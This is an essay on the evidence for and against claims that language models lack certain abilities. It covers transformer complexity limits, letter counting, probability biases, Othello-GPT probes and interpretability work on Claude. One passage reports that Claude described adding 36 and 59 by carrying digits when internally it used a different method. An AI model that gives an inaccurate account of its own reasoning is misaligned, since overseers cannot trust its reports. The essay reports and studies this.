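Five numbered balls sit in five numbered places, with ball 1 in place 1 and so on. Someone swaps the balls in places 1 and 3, then the balls in places 3 and 5. Ball 5 is now in place 3. If the swaps had been made in the opposite order, ball 5 would be in place 1. Because the order matters, the natural way to follow a long list of swaps is to update the arrangement after each one. A light switch is much simpler. If the light starts off, we can tell whether it is on after a long list of flips just from whether the number of flips is odd or even, and several people could count different parts of the list at the same time.

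Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use both examples to explain what a transformer probably can't do in a single pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is, and each layer works on all the tokens at once. If a problem needs more sequential steps as the list grows, the transformer will eventually run out of layers.

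In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this idea into a theorem by proving that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. This class is defined using circuits of simple gates, each of which checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are on. A problem is in TC0 if such circuits can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The depth of the circuits, which is the longest chain of gates between input and output, must not grow with the length. The light switch problem is in TC0 because these gates are good at counting, but computer scientists believe that the ball problem is not in TC0.

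Nobody has proved this belief. It follows from a widely held conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class that contains the ball problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) says it is still an open question whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including the ball problem.

The theorem also assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, which is true of real models. More importantly, it only covers perfect answers on sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the input is short. Their proof also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do whenever they write more than one token.

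### What changes when the model writes down its steps

A model that writes the new arrangement after every swap doesn't have to follow the whole list in one pass. In each pass, it only has to find the latest arrangement and apply one more swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that, in general, how much intermediate tokens help depends on how fast their number grows with the length of the input.

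| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Growing with the logarithm of the input length | At most slightly more |
| Growing in proportion to the input length | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the ball problem |
| Growing as a power of the input length | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

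Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of intermediate tokens. So the TC0 theorem does not show that a chatbot that reasons in writing is unable to follow long sequences of steps. But the positive results show only that suitable weights exist for a somewhat idealised transformer, not that training will find them. Running a large model a polynomial number of times may also take far too much computation.

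He, Fan and colleagues (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026) tested the theory on a close variant of the ball problem with 60 possible arrangements, where a random guess is right 1.67% of the time. They trained small transformers to write down the arrangement after every move, and these models solved lists of up to 128 moves perfectly. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. The models did no better than guessing even when they wrote down every second arrangement or fewer.

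He and colleagues also trained transformers to answer without writing any steps. A network with two layers could track about 8 moves, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. These results are what the theorem leads us to expect, and they also show where the limit falls, which the theorem does not. Large language models have dozens of layers, so the theorem alone is no reason to expect one to fail on a list of 20 swaps.

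The results for larger models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues described the problem in words to several versions of the openly available model Qwen3. With its full reasoning, the version with 32 billion weights was right 62% of the time after four moves and 29% after eight. Without reasoning, or with filler in its place, no version scored above 3%. He and colleagues treat these results as consistent with their theory, and they are, because the theory only sets an upper limit on performance. But it doesn't explain the failures. Without reasoning, the models did just as badly on two comparison problems that are inside TC0, and four moves is fewer than the tiny two-layer network could track. Presumably, Qwen3 had never learned to solve these problems in one pass, though a transformer of its size could.

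Qwen3's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, fell by 82 percentage points when He and colleagues replaced its reasoning with filler. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning made hardly any difference, apparently because the model could still find the one that stated the answer. The model clearly depended on what it had written. But nobody knows how much of competition mathematics lies outside TC0, so we can't conclude that every transformer would need to write as much.

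Some products do answer in a single pass. He and colleagues mention Jev, a model announced in September 2026 for jobs such as classifying and routing requests. It returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any reasoning, so the limit applies to it in full. That would matter a lot for following the state of a long computer program, but probably very little for sending complaints to the right department.

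### Why "strawberry" was hard

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model never receives the word as a sequence of letters. It might receive three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", each as an identifying number, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model can learn this only indirectly, for example from text in which people spell words out.

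A person who has heard the word "strawberry" but never seen it written might also miscount the r's, and we wouldn't conclude that this person can't count. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly describe the model's failure as closer to a limit of perception than of cognition. Here, a fact about the mechanism explains the failure without showing that the model lacks the more general ability to count.

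The evidence for this explanation is mixed, although it is so neat that people often repeat it as if it were settled. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes an experiment that altered words so that the software would split them into single letters. No alteration helped all the models, and the study concluded that tokens were not to blame. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words and found that errors were unrelated to how common the words or tokens were. The models mostly went wrong when several letters appeared more than once.

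Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, object that altering a word also makes it unlike anything in the training text, which could itself cause errors. They left the words unaltered and looked for patterns in the models' mistakes. How a word was split into tokens was only weakly related to whether models counted a given letter correctly. The word's length and the number of times the letter occurred mattered more. But models did worse at locating a letter when it was inside a long token. Tokens may therefore hide a letter's position more than its presence. Locating letters was also much harder for models than counting them. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but located its last occurrence only 63% of the time.

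*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found stronger signs that tokens matter. It compared English words with random strings of the same length, such as "xqfb". The difference was statistically clear in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. They should have been harder if models relied on having seen a word before. They were probably easier because they split into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 letters against 3.2 for English, so less of the spelling is hidden.

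Larni and colleagues also asked models how many letters a word had. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 98% for English words that were a single token to 46% for words of six or more tokens. The number of tokens may not explain the whole drop, because words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and Uzan and Pinter had already found that longer words are harder.

Newer models do better, although size seems to matter as much as age. In the Qwen3.5 family, the model with 2 billion weights gave the length of a string correctly 70% of the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 96% of the time. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several small models from 2024 counted letters little better than chance, and that some answered "1" almost regardless of the word. Even the best model that Larni and colleagues tested succeeded only 7% of the time at copying out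 the characters between two given positions in a document of a few hundred words. None of these tests included the leading systems of 2026, which are much larger.

A model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" directly may still be able to get around the problem. If it first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter becomes its own token, and the model can count them. It could also run a line of code. Uzan and Pinter mention both workarounds.

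### Predicting errors from the training task

A model's training task can also suggest testable predictions. McCoy, Yao and colleagues made such predictions in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by reasoning as biologists do about animals. Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds and has to find them months later, so a biologist would expect it to remember places better than a related bird that stores less food, and experiments have found that it does. The equivalent task for a language model is giving high probability to the text people write.

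McCoy and colleagues predicted from this that models would do better when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. One of their tasks was to decode a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To decode it, one moves each letter back the same number of places, whether or not the message makes sense. But when a model's predictions for some of the letters are uncertain, its output should tend towards a sentence that people might plausibly write.

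GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. Some of its errors show a bias toward familiar text. For example, it decoded a remark that something had not been entirely planned as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

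McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would be better at common tasks than at rare ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also did much better with the cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, which is popular on the internet, than with the one that shifts them by 12.

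These results show that GPT-4 had some ability to decode ciphers, but that the ability was unreliable. A system that couldn't decode at all would practically never produce an unlikely string of words exactly right, and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at its better score, on ordinary sentences, would overestimate how well it could decode, because a model that has worked out half the letters of an ordinary sentence can guess the rest.

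People are also drawn to the familiar. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that many people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although Noah built the ark. Nobody infers that these people can't tell Moses from Noah. Similarly, an effect of probability on a model's accuracy is evidence about how and when the model fails, but the effect alone doesn't show that the model lacks an ability.

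OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, allowed another test of the theory because OpenAI had trained it to reason as well as to predict text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did far better than earlier models on the rare tasks. It made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning for the unlikely ones. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

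McCoy and colleagues say this fits their approach, since o1's abilities should reflect both kinds of training. It does, but a fairly wide range of other results would fit too. If they attribute improvement to training on reasoning and any remaining weakness to training on prediction, they need to state in advance how large each effect should be. The original experiment tested a prediction that could more easily have failed. Anyone can test a newer model the same way by giving it equally long messages, half of them likely and half unlikely, and comparing the scores.

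### What a valid limit needs

These cases suggest that an argument from a fact about the mechanism must meet four conditions to show that a model lacks an ability people have.

- The fact has to be true of the system that people are talking about. A limit on single-pass answers applies to Jev, but not to a chatbot that can write out its steps.
- The limit has to take effect at the sizes of task that matter. A theorem about sufficiently long lists doesn't tell us whether a model can follow 20 swaps until someone finds out how long "sufficiently long" is.
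- The argument must not rule out people as well. A limit that applies to everyone may be perfectly real, but it can't be what separates models from us.
- The argument has to yield a forecast that could fail. Otherwise we have no way to tell a limit from an unflattering description.

The TC0 theorem meets the third condition, at least for a single pass. A person reading a list of swaps can keep the current arrangement in mind and update it after each line for as long as they can concentrate. A transformer that has to answer in one pass can't do this, which is why writing down intermediate steps helps it so much.

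### Can a model learn from text that objects move with the table?

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a model could not learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He reasoned that nobody bothers to write down something so obvious.

LeCun deserves credit for making a claim that could be proved wrong, which many critics of language models don't do. Chatbots trained on text soon proved it wrong by giving the right answer. The argument's weak step is from "no text states this" to "no text can teach this". People write about waiters who carry glasses on trays, drinks that spill when somebody bumps the table, and luggage that travels with the train. A model that had learned that things usually move with whatever they are resting on could better predict how such passages continue. Human readers also learn a great deal from text that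 no sentence states.

Some things about the physical world may still be impossible to learn from text. Millière and Buckner think it is reasonable to ask whether a model trained only to predict text can represent the world that the text describes, and the training data surely affects how well it can. LeCun might have had a stronger case with an ability that depends on details people rarely put into words, such as judging from the feel of a tray when a glass is about to tip. But a critic would still have to explain why those details can't be learned from text, and then test a model trained only on text.

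### Does a formula cap creativity?

In 2025 the creativity researcher David Cropley made a more rigorous-looking argument that a language model's creativity has a ceiling. Creative work has to be both novel and effective, so he measured creativity by multiplying the two. For a language model, he took a word's effectiveness to be its probability, p, and its novelty to be 1 − p. On this measure, the more likely a word is, the better it fits and the less new it is. Creativity is then p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5.

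The algebra is correct, but it doesn't depend on any property of language models. Any two quantities that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25. The ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that a word gains novelty only by losing an equal amount of effectiveness.

We can test this assumption by applying the formula to a whole text. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens and gives each of them a probability of 0.9. Each token scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. But the probability of the whole text is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. If effectiveness is probability, the text is almost completely ineffective, and its creativity score is also about 0.00003. Yet the text might be a working computer program or a very good joke, which would be effective however unlikely the model was to produce those exact tokens.

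If we judge effectiveness separately, for instance by running the program, the ceiling no longer applies. The text's novelty on Cropley's measure is 0.99997 and its effectiveness might be close to 1, so their product might be too. That doesn't show that the model is creative, because almost any text of 100 tokens is improbable, including a dull letter from a bank. The probability of a text is therefore a poor measure of both its novelty and its effectiveness.

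If the formula is meant only for individual words, and a string of middling choices adds up to middling work, then the formula applies to people as well. Every word in a poem by Emily Dickinson has some probability given the words before it, and under this formula none of them can score more than 0.25. No poem written by a model could show that the formula was wrong, because every word in it would also score 0.25 or less. A forecast of how readers will rate a model's poems could fail, but we couldn't derive one from the formula without evidence of how its scores correspond to readers' ratings.

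## What can be learned from looking inside a model?

The same transformer design can produce a good model or a bad one, so you can't tell from the design how a particular trained model gets its answers. To find that out, researchers have to study the numbers inside the model. Testing it from outside might not be enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used the lookup machine mentioned earlier to argue that a system could behave exactly like an intelligent person without being intelligent.

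### A machine that looks up its replies

To build Block's machine, a large team of programmers would list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The tester answers, and the machine narrows its search to conversations that begin with those three sentences. It has a sensible reply to anything the tester could type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply, including any clever puns.

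Block says the machine has the capacity to give sensible replies, which also follows from the conditional analysis of abilities. But he thinks it lacks intelligence, because other people did all the thinking. He compares it to a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but we learn nothing about Jones from them. Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. If he is right, Block's example doesn't show that we need to look inside.

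A language model can't be a complete table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 10^470, far more than a model with ten trillion (10^13) weights could store. Most of these texts are gibberish, but leaving those out still leaves too many. Block discusses a rough guess that there are 10^15 meaningful English sentences of 20 words. Four such sentences make a text of around 100 tokens, and there are 10^60 ways to choose them.

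Counting possible texts cannot rule out the less extreme possibility that a language model could combine a lot of memorised text with a lot of tricks. Block points out that a machine only has to converse as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things. It might manage with a much smaller table and some tricks like ELIZA's.

### Reading a model's activity, then changing it

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute for each token. To find out whether they contain certain information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. They run thousands of sentences through the model, record the activations, and label each sentence by hand or with software. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, computes a score w · x + b, where x is the list of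 activations and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. A positive score might mean "plural" and a negative score "singular". If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information.

A probe, which is a classifier trained to extract information from a model's internal states, may find information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing wooden letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond can read. Similarly, a powerful probe can itself do much of the processing needed to extract the information.

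Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations while the model is running and checking whether its output changes as expected. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe in their 2026 survey, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model became worse at choosing the right verb form, so it must have been using that information.

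Using a probe and then changing the model's activations can also help explain a mistake. Suppose a model writes "The keys to the cabinet is". Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether the probe classifies the subject as singular. If it does, researchers can change the activations to "plural" and let the model continue. If the model now writes "are", it had probably matched the verb correctly to a subject it had misidentified. Only marking the sentence wrong would not distinguish this from an inability to match verbs at all.

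### A model that keeps track of a board it has never seen

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

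In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, without the rules or the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

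The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. A more flexible kind of probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time on the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. This comparison matters more than the raw score because even the untrained network carries some traces of the moves.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to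 0.06. Since no game in the training data could have led to those boards, the model can't have been recalling what came next in a similar game.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) guessed that the network might record each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time. They could also flip a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

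*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats Othello-GPT as evidence of a kind of understanding and considers a good objection. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, yet a program could find the jet stream in its simulated winds, and nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form, that the stored squares seem to be arranged rather like the real ones, and that changing the stored board changes the moves.

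I think the interventions are the strongest of these replies, but they don't separate the two cases. If someone moved the jet stream in a climate simulation, the simulated storms would move too. The interventions do show that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board and uses it to choose moves. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what else one thinks understanding requires, and another probe won't settle that.

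Othello-GPT also doesn't seem to track the board with a single procedure. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use simpler rules once few squares are empty, although changing the stored board still changed its moves late in the game. Millière and Buckner report later research that found a "bag of heuristics", many small, local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is nearly always right. They also note that there is no evidence that the model looks ahead to find good moves. Its training games were random, so looking ahead would not have helped it predict the moves.

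Othello-GPT is a tiny model trained only on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) criticised the reliance on probes and repeated the work using other methods on seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the models developed very similar representations of the board. This makes the result less likely to be peculiar to one network, but a board with 64 squares and fixed rules is still much easier to track than the world.

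### Rhymes and sums in Claude

Interventions also work on large commercial models. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that became strong when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that mentioned it in any of several languages. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers fixed this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern affects the output, but such a crude intervention is less informative than changing one disc and getting exactly the right new set of moves.

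In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a more detailed study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now about two years old. Because the model's own components are hard to interpret, they trained a substitute network to imitate them using "features", each responding to something more recognisable, such as a particular word or a number ending in 6. They traced how these features influenced each other on a given prompt, then tested this account by intervening on the original model.

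One prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line that ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of that line, which suggests that it selected possible rhymes in advance, even though it produces one token at a time. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

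So although the model outputs its words one at a time, it can choose a later word first and write towards it. This planning covers only a single line of verse. It refutes the claim that a next-token predictor can't look ahead at all, but it doesn't show whether Claude can plan something as long as a novel.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One set of features estimated the total as roughly 92. Another computed the last digit of the sum, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

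When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That is a good explanation of how to add, and training text contains many like it, but the model had used a different method. Nobody could have discovered the actual method by asking Claude in a chat window, as Astral Codex Ten remarks in a footnote about another of Claude's mechanisms.

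Other models also seem to add by combining rough clues. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced simple arithmetic in several openly available models, including Llama 3. They found that a fairly small set of neurons accounted for most of the models' arithmetic. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and made some answers more probable. No single neuron was reliable, but together they usually made the right answer the most probable. Switching off the neurons relevant to a particular kind of problem made the model worse at that kind. The researchers concluded that the models neither followed one general algorithm nor looked up memorised answers.

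These findings are useful because they suggest where a model will fail. The method Claude used for 36 + 59 needs an estimate within five of the true total. If the estimate is a bit too low, the answer will be 85, and if it is too high, 105. A child who forgets to carry the 1 will also answer 85, but never 105. For two eight-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be within five of a total that might be around a hundred million, and getting the last digit right would hardly help. A model that used only this method would therefore add short numbers well and long ones badly. If a model can add long numbers, it must have another method or write down its working.

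### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Good predictions don't show that a model has found the explanation a scientist would give. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The model became good at predicting where a planet would go next. According to Newton, the force behind this motion is G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

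Vafa and colleagues tested for this law by training the model a little further, to predict the force on a planet, rather than by examining its activations. If the model had already organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law, it should have learned the new task easily and performed it correctly on new cases. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers used software to find the formula that best fitted them, the formula was not Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

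It seems fair to say that the model can predict orbits. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them, and his work still counts as astronomy. But the model had evidently not learned something that would have let it move easily from orbits to forces, and its accuracy on orbits did not reveal this.

The contrast with Othello probably comes from the training tasks. Listing the legal moves is very hard without knowing where the discs are, so a network that gets good at this is likely to track them. Continuing an orbit without knowing the force is easier, because the planet's recent positions show a good deal about where it is heading. So whether a network that predicts well learns a model of the underlying world depends on how well it could have predicted without one.

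### Does the process have to resemble ours?

Beckmann and Queloz think the right internal organisation can justify saying a model understands. They describe understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels. A model might connect many descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It might connect things into facts and keep those facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does with the board. Or it might find a principle that unifies many facts, so that it no longer needs to memorise them separately. They accept that one model can have mechanisms at all these levels and also rely on cruder tricks, sometimes for the same task.

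This is more informative than asking whether "AI" understands, because the answer can differ from one task to the next. But an unfamiliar mechanism doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Block himself made this point by imagining that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. For instance, Martians might translate English sentences into a special logical language before drawing inferences from them, while humans draw the inferences directly. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His argument excludes only one kind of process, looking up replies that somebody else has prepared.

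Block admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information. We don't need to settle this to say that a system can add, because reliable success is enough, whether the system carries the 1 or combines an estimate with a last digit. The mechanism matters because it helps us judge how far that success extends. Block's machine never fails within an hour because he stipulated that its table covers every conversation of that length. Real systems always have gaps, and two that score equally well on short sums may perform very differently on long ones.

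### Why an explanation can look like a debunking

An explanation of how a system adds must eventually describe parts that can't add, so finding such parts doesn't show that the system can't add. Tracing how Claude adds 36 + 59 revealed an estimate and a rule about last digits. The answer might have seemed like a small piece of mathematical thought before this was known, and it may seem like less now, but any successful explanation would have that effect.

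Human brains sound just as strange when described in detail. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, mentions research on the brain cells that help people keep track of where they are. It describes the cells' activity in terms of "high-dimensional toroidal attractor manifolds", which are roughly doughnut shapes in many dimensions. People aren't aware of these shapes when they find their way home, but nobody thinks the discovery shows that they were never navigating.

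Some explanations show that an apparent ability isn't real. Those of Jones's chess and Block's machine do so by showing that someone else did the work. The explanation of Claude's addition doesn't show that, since the model worked out both the estimate and the last digit from the numbers in the question. If researchers had found a stored copy of "36 + 59 = 95", the credit for the answer would belong to whoever wrote that down.

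Block might not accept this test. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and so behaves just as that person would. Nobody prepared its replies, but he thinks it isn't intelligent, because it is computing particle paths and not doing philosophy. He says the case needs more discussion, and it seems to me much less clear than the table, because if the computer produces a new and valid argument, no one else came up with it.

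### How much has anyone traced?

Researchers have learned very little so far from looking inside models. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. Even in those cases, they explained only part of what the model did. The method analyses a substitute network that doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to one earlier token and not another. The prompts were mostly short, and a single one could take a person hours to analyse. Nobody has traced the thousands of tokens that a current model may write while solving a hard mathematical problem.

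Researchers may also find a mechanism that doesn't decide the model's answer. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study of syllogisms, short arguments like the earlier one about Socrates. The language models had a circuit for syllogisms that worked the same way whatever the argument was about. But when the valid conclusion conflicted with what the models had learned about the world, other parts of the network could override the circuit. Someone who had seen only the circuit would have expected the models to reason correctly, and someone who had seen only the wrong answers might have concluded that they had no general method.

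Failing to find a mechanism is even weaker evidence. In 2022, Li and colleagues looked for a linear record of the Othello board in a network, found none, and concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, Nanda and colleagues found a linear record in the same network by labelling the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

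## How can a test tell an ability from memorised answers or shortcuts?

Researchers have traced only a small part of what happens inside large models, so for most abilities the evidence has to come from tests. But a model can answer a test question correctly because it has the ability, because its training data contained the answer, or because it uses a shortcut, such as a word in the question that usually goes with a certain answer. To tell these apart, a tester can change the question so that a memorised answer or a shortcut no longer helps.

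Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor should begin to suspect that she cheated, or that he has been reusing questions and she has memorised the answers. Applied to a language model, this is the argument from brittleness:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
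2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

When a model fails a variant of a test it passed, we should become less confident that it has the ability, but the drop should be smaller if a system with the ability would often fail that variant too. Suppose we think the model is equally likely to have the ability or only a shortcut, and it then fails a variant. If a system with the ability would fail this variant 10% of the time, and a system with only a shortcut would fail it 80% of the time, the chance that the model has the ability drops from 50% to 11%. If the variant is so awkward that even a system with the ability would fail it 60% of the time, the chance drops only to 43%.

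A useful variant of a test question is one that a system relying on a shortcut would get wrong, but that is no harder than the original for a system with the ability. Most disputes about brittle models concern whether the variant was harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

### Changing the question

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash that kills the father. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and language models reliably gave it. Grzankowski and colleagues recount that in 2024 models kept giving this answer when people changed the story so that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man.

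This is a good variant because it is easier than the original for anyone who reads it carefully, while relying on a memory of the riddle leads to the wrong answer. The failure is strong evidence that the models matched the story to a familiar one. It is much weaker evidence for one commentator's conclusion that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation". People who fall for the question about Moses and the Ark make the same kind of mistake, yet they can reason well about other things. To find out whether a model can also reason well about other things, a tester would need to alter many ordinary stories that nobody has made into riddles.

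The psychologist Tomer Ullman used the same approach in 2023 on false-belief tasks, which test whether children understand that people can believe things that aren't true. In one task, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what this person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could answer questions like this. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that the person would expect chocolate. This small change makes popcorn the correct answer, so a model that relies on the label will get it wrong.

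Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem makes a memorised answer useless. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school word problems into templates in which they could vary the names and numbers. The models did somewhat worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence. For example, a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

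Both changes could also make a problem harder for a system that can do the mathematics. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, which a tester can check by giving the model the same sums without the story. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so the irrelevant sentence would probably lead some pupils to subtract the five kiwis too. We can't tell how much of the drop is specific to models unless someone gives the altered problems to pupils.

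These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and the variants are less useful now. People have discussed the altered riddle so widely that a newer model may have seen the correct answer in training. If a 2026 model gets it right, we learn little about its ability, and we would need to test it on a new variant.

### Has the model seen the question before?

The most direct way to rule out contamination is to write new questions after the model's training has finished. It is hard to show that an older test is contaminated, because developers rarely publish their training data.

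It is also unclear how new a question has to be. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a false-belief task with different character names is technically new, but a model that had memorised the original could solve it with little else. Testers who instead demand questions unlike anything in the training data set a stricter standard for models than for people, whose scores on reasoning tests also depend heavily on what they have seen before and how the question is put. No general threshold seems to exist, but a tester can still state which shortcut a new question rules out. Changing the names rules out word-for-word recall, and making the bag transparent also rules out relying on the label.

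Comparing models with people can give a reason to look for contamination, though it doesn't prove it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues noted in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 problems. One explanation is that the training data contained more of the 2024 problems, or discussions of them. But different people enter each year, so the human scores may have risen because the entrants were better rather than because the problems were easier.

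### Are people and models taking the same test?

Testers often compare a model with people who had more help. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a dispute about this in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. It concerns sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets has are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant noun "keys". Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no introduction. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more deeply nested clauses than the people had been given.

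A worked example can make a test unfair by giving away the answer, or a pattern that leads to it, and Lampinen's result doesn't rule this out. A fair comparison should give people and models the same chance to find out what the task is, then test them on items that the examples don't solve.

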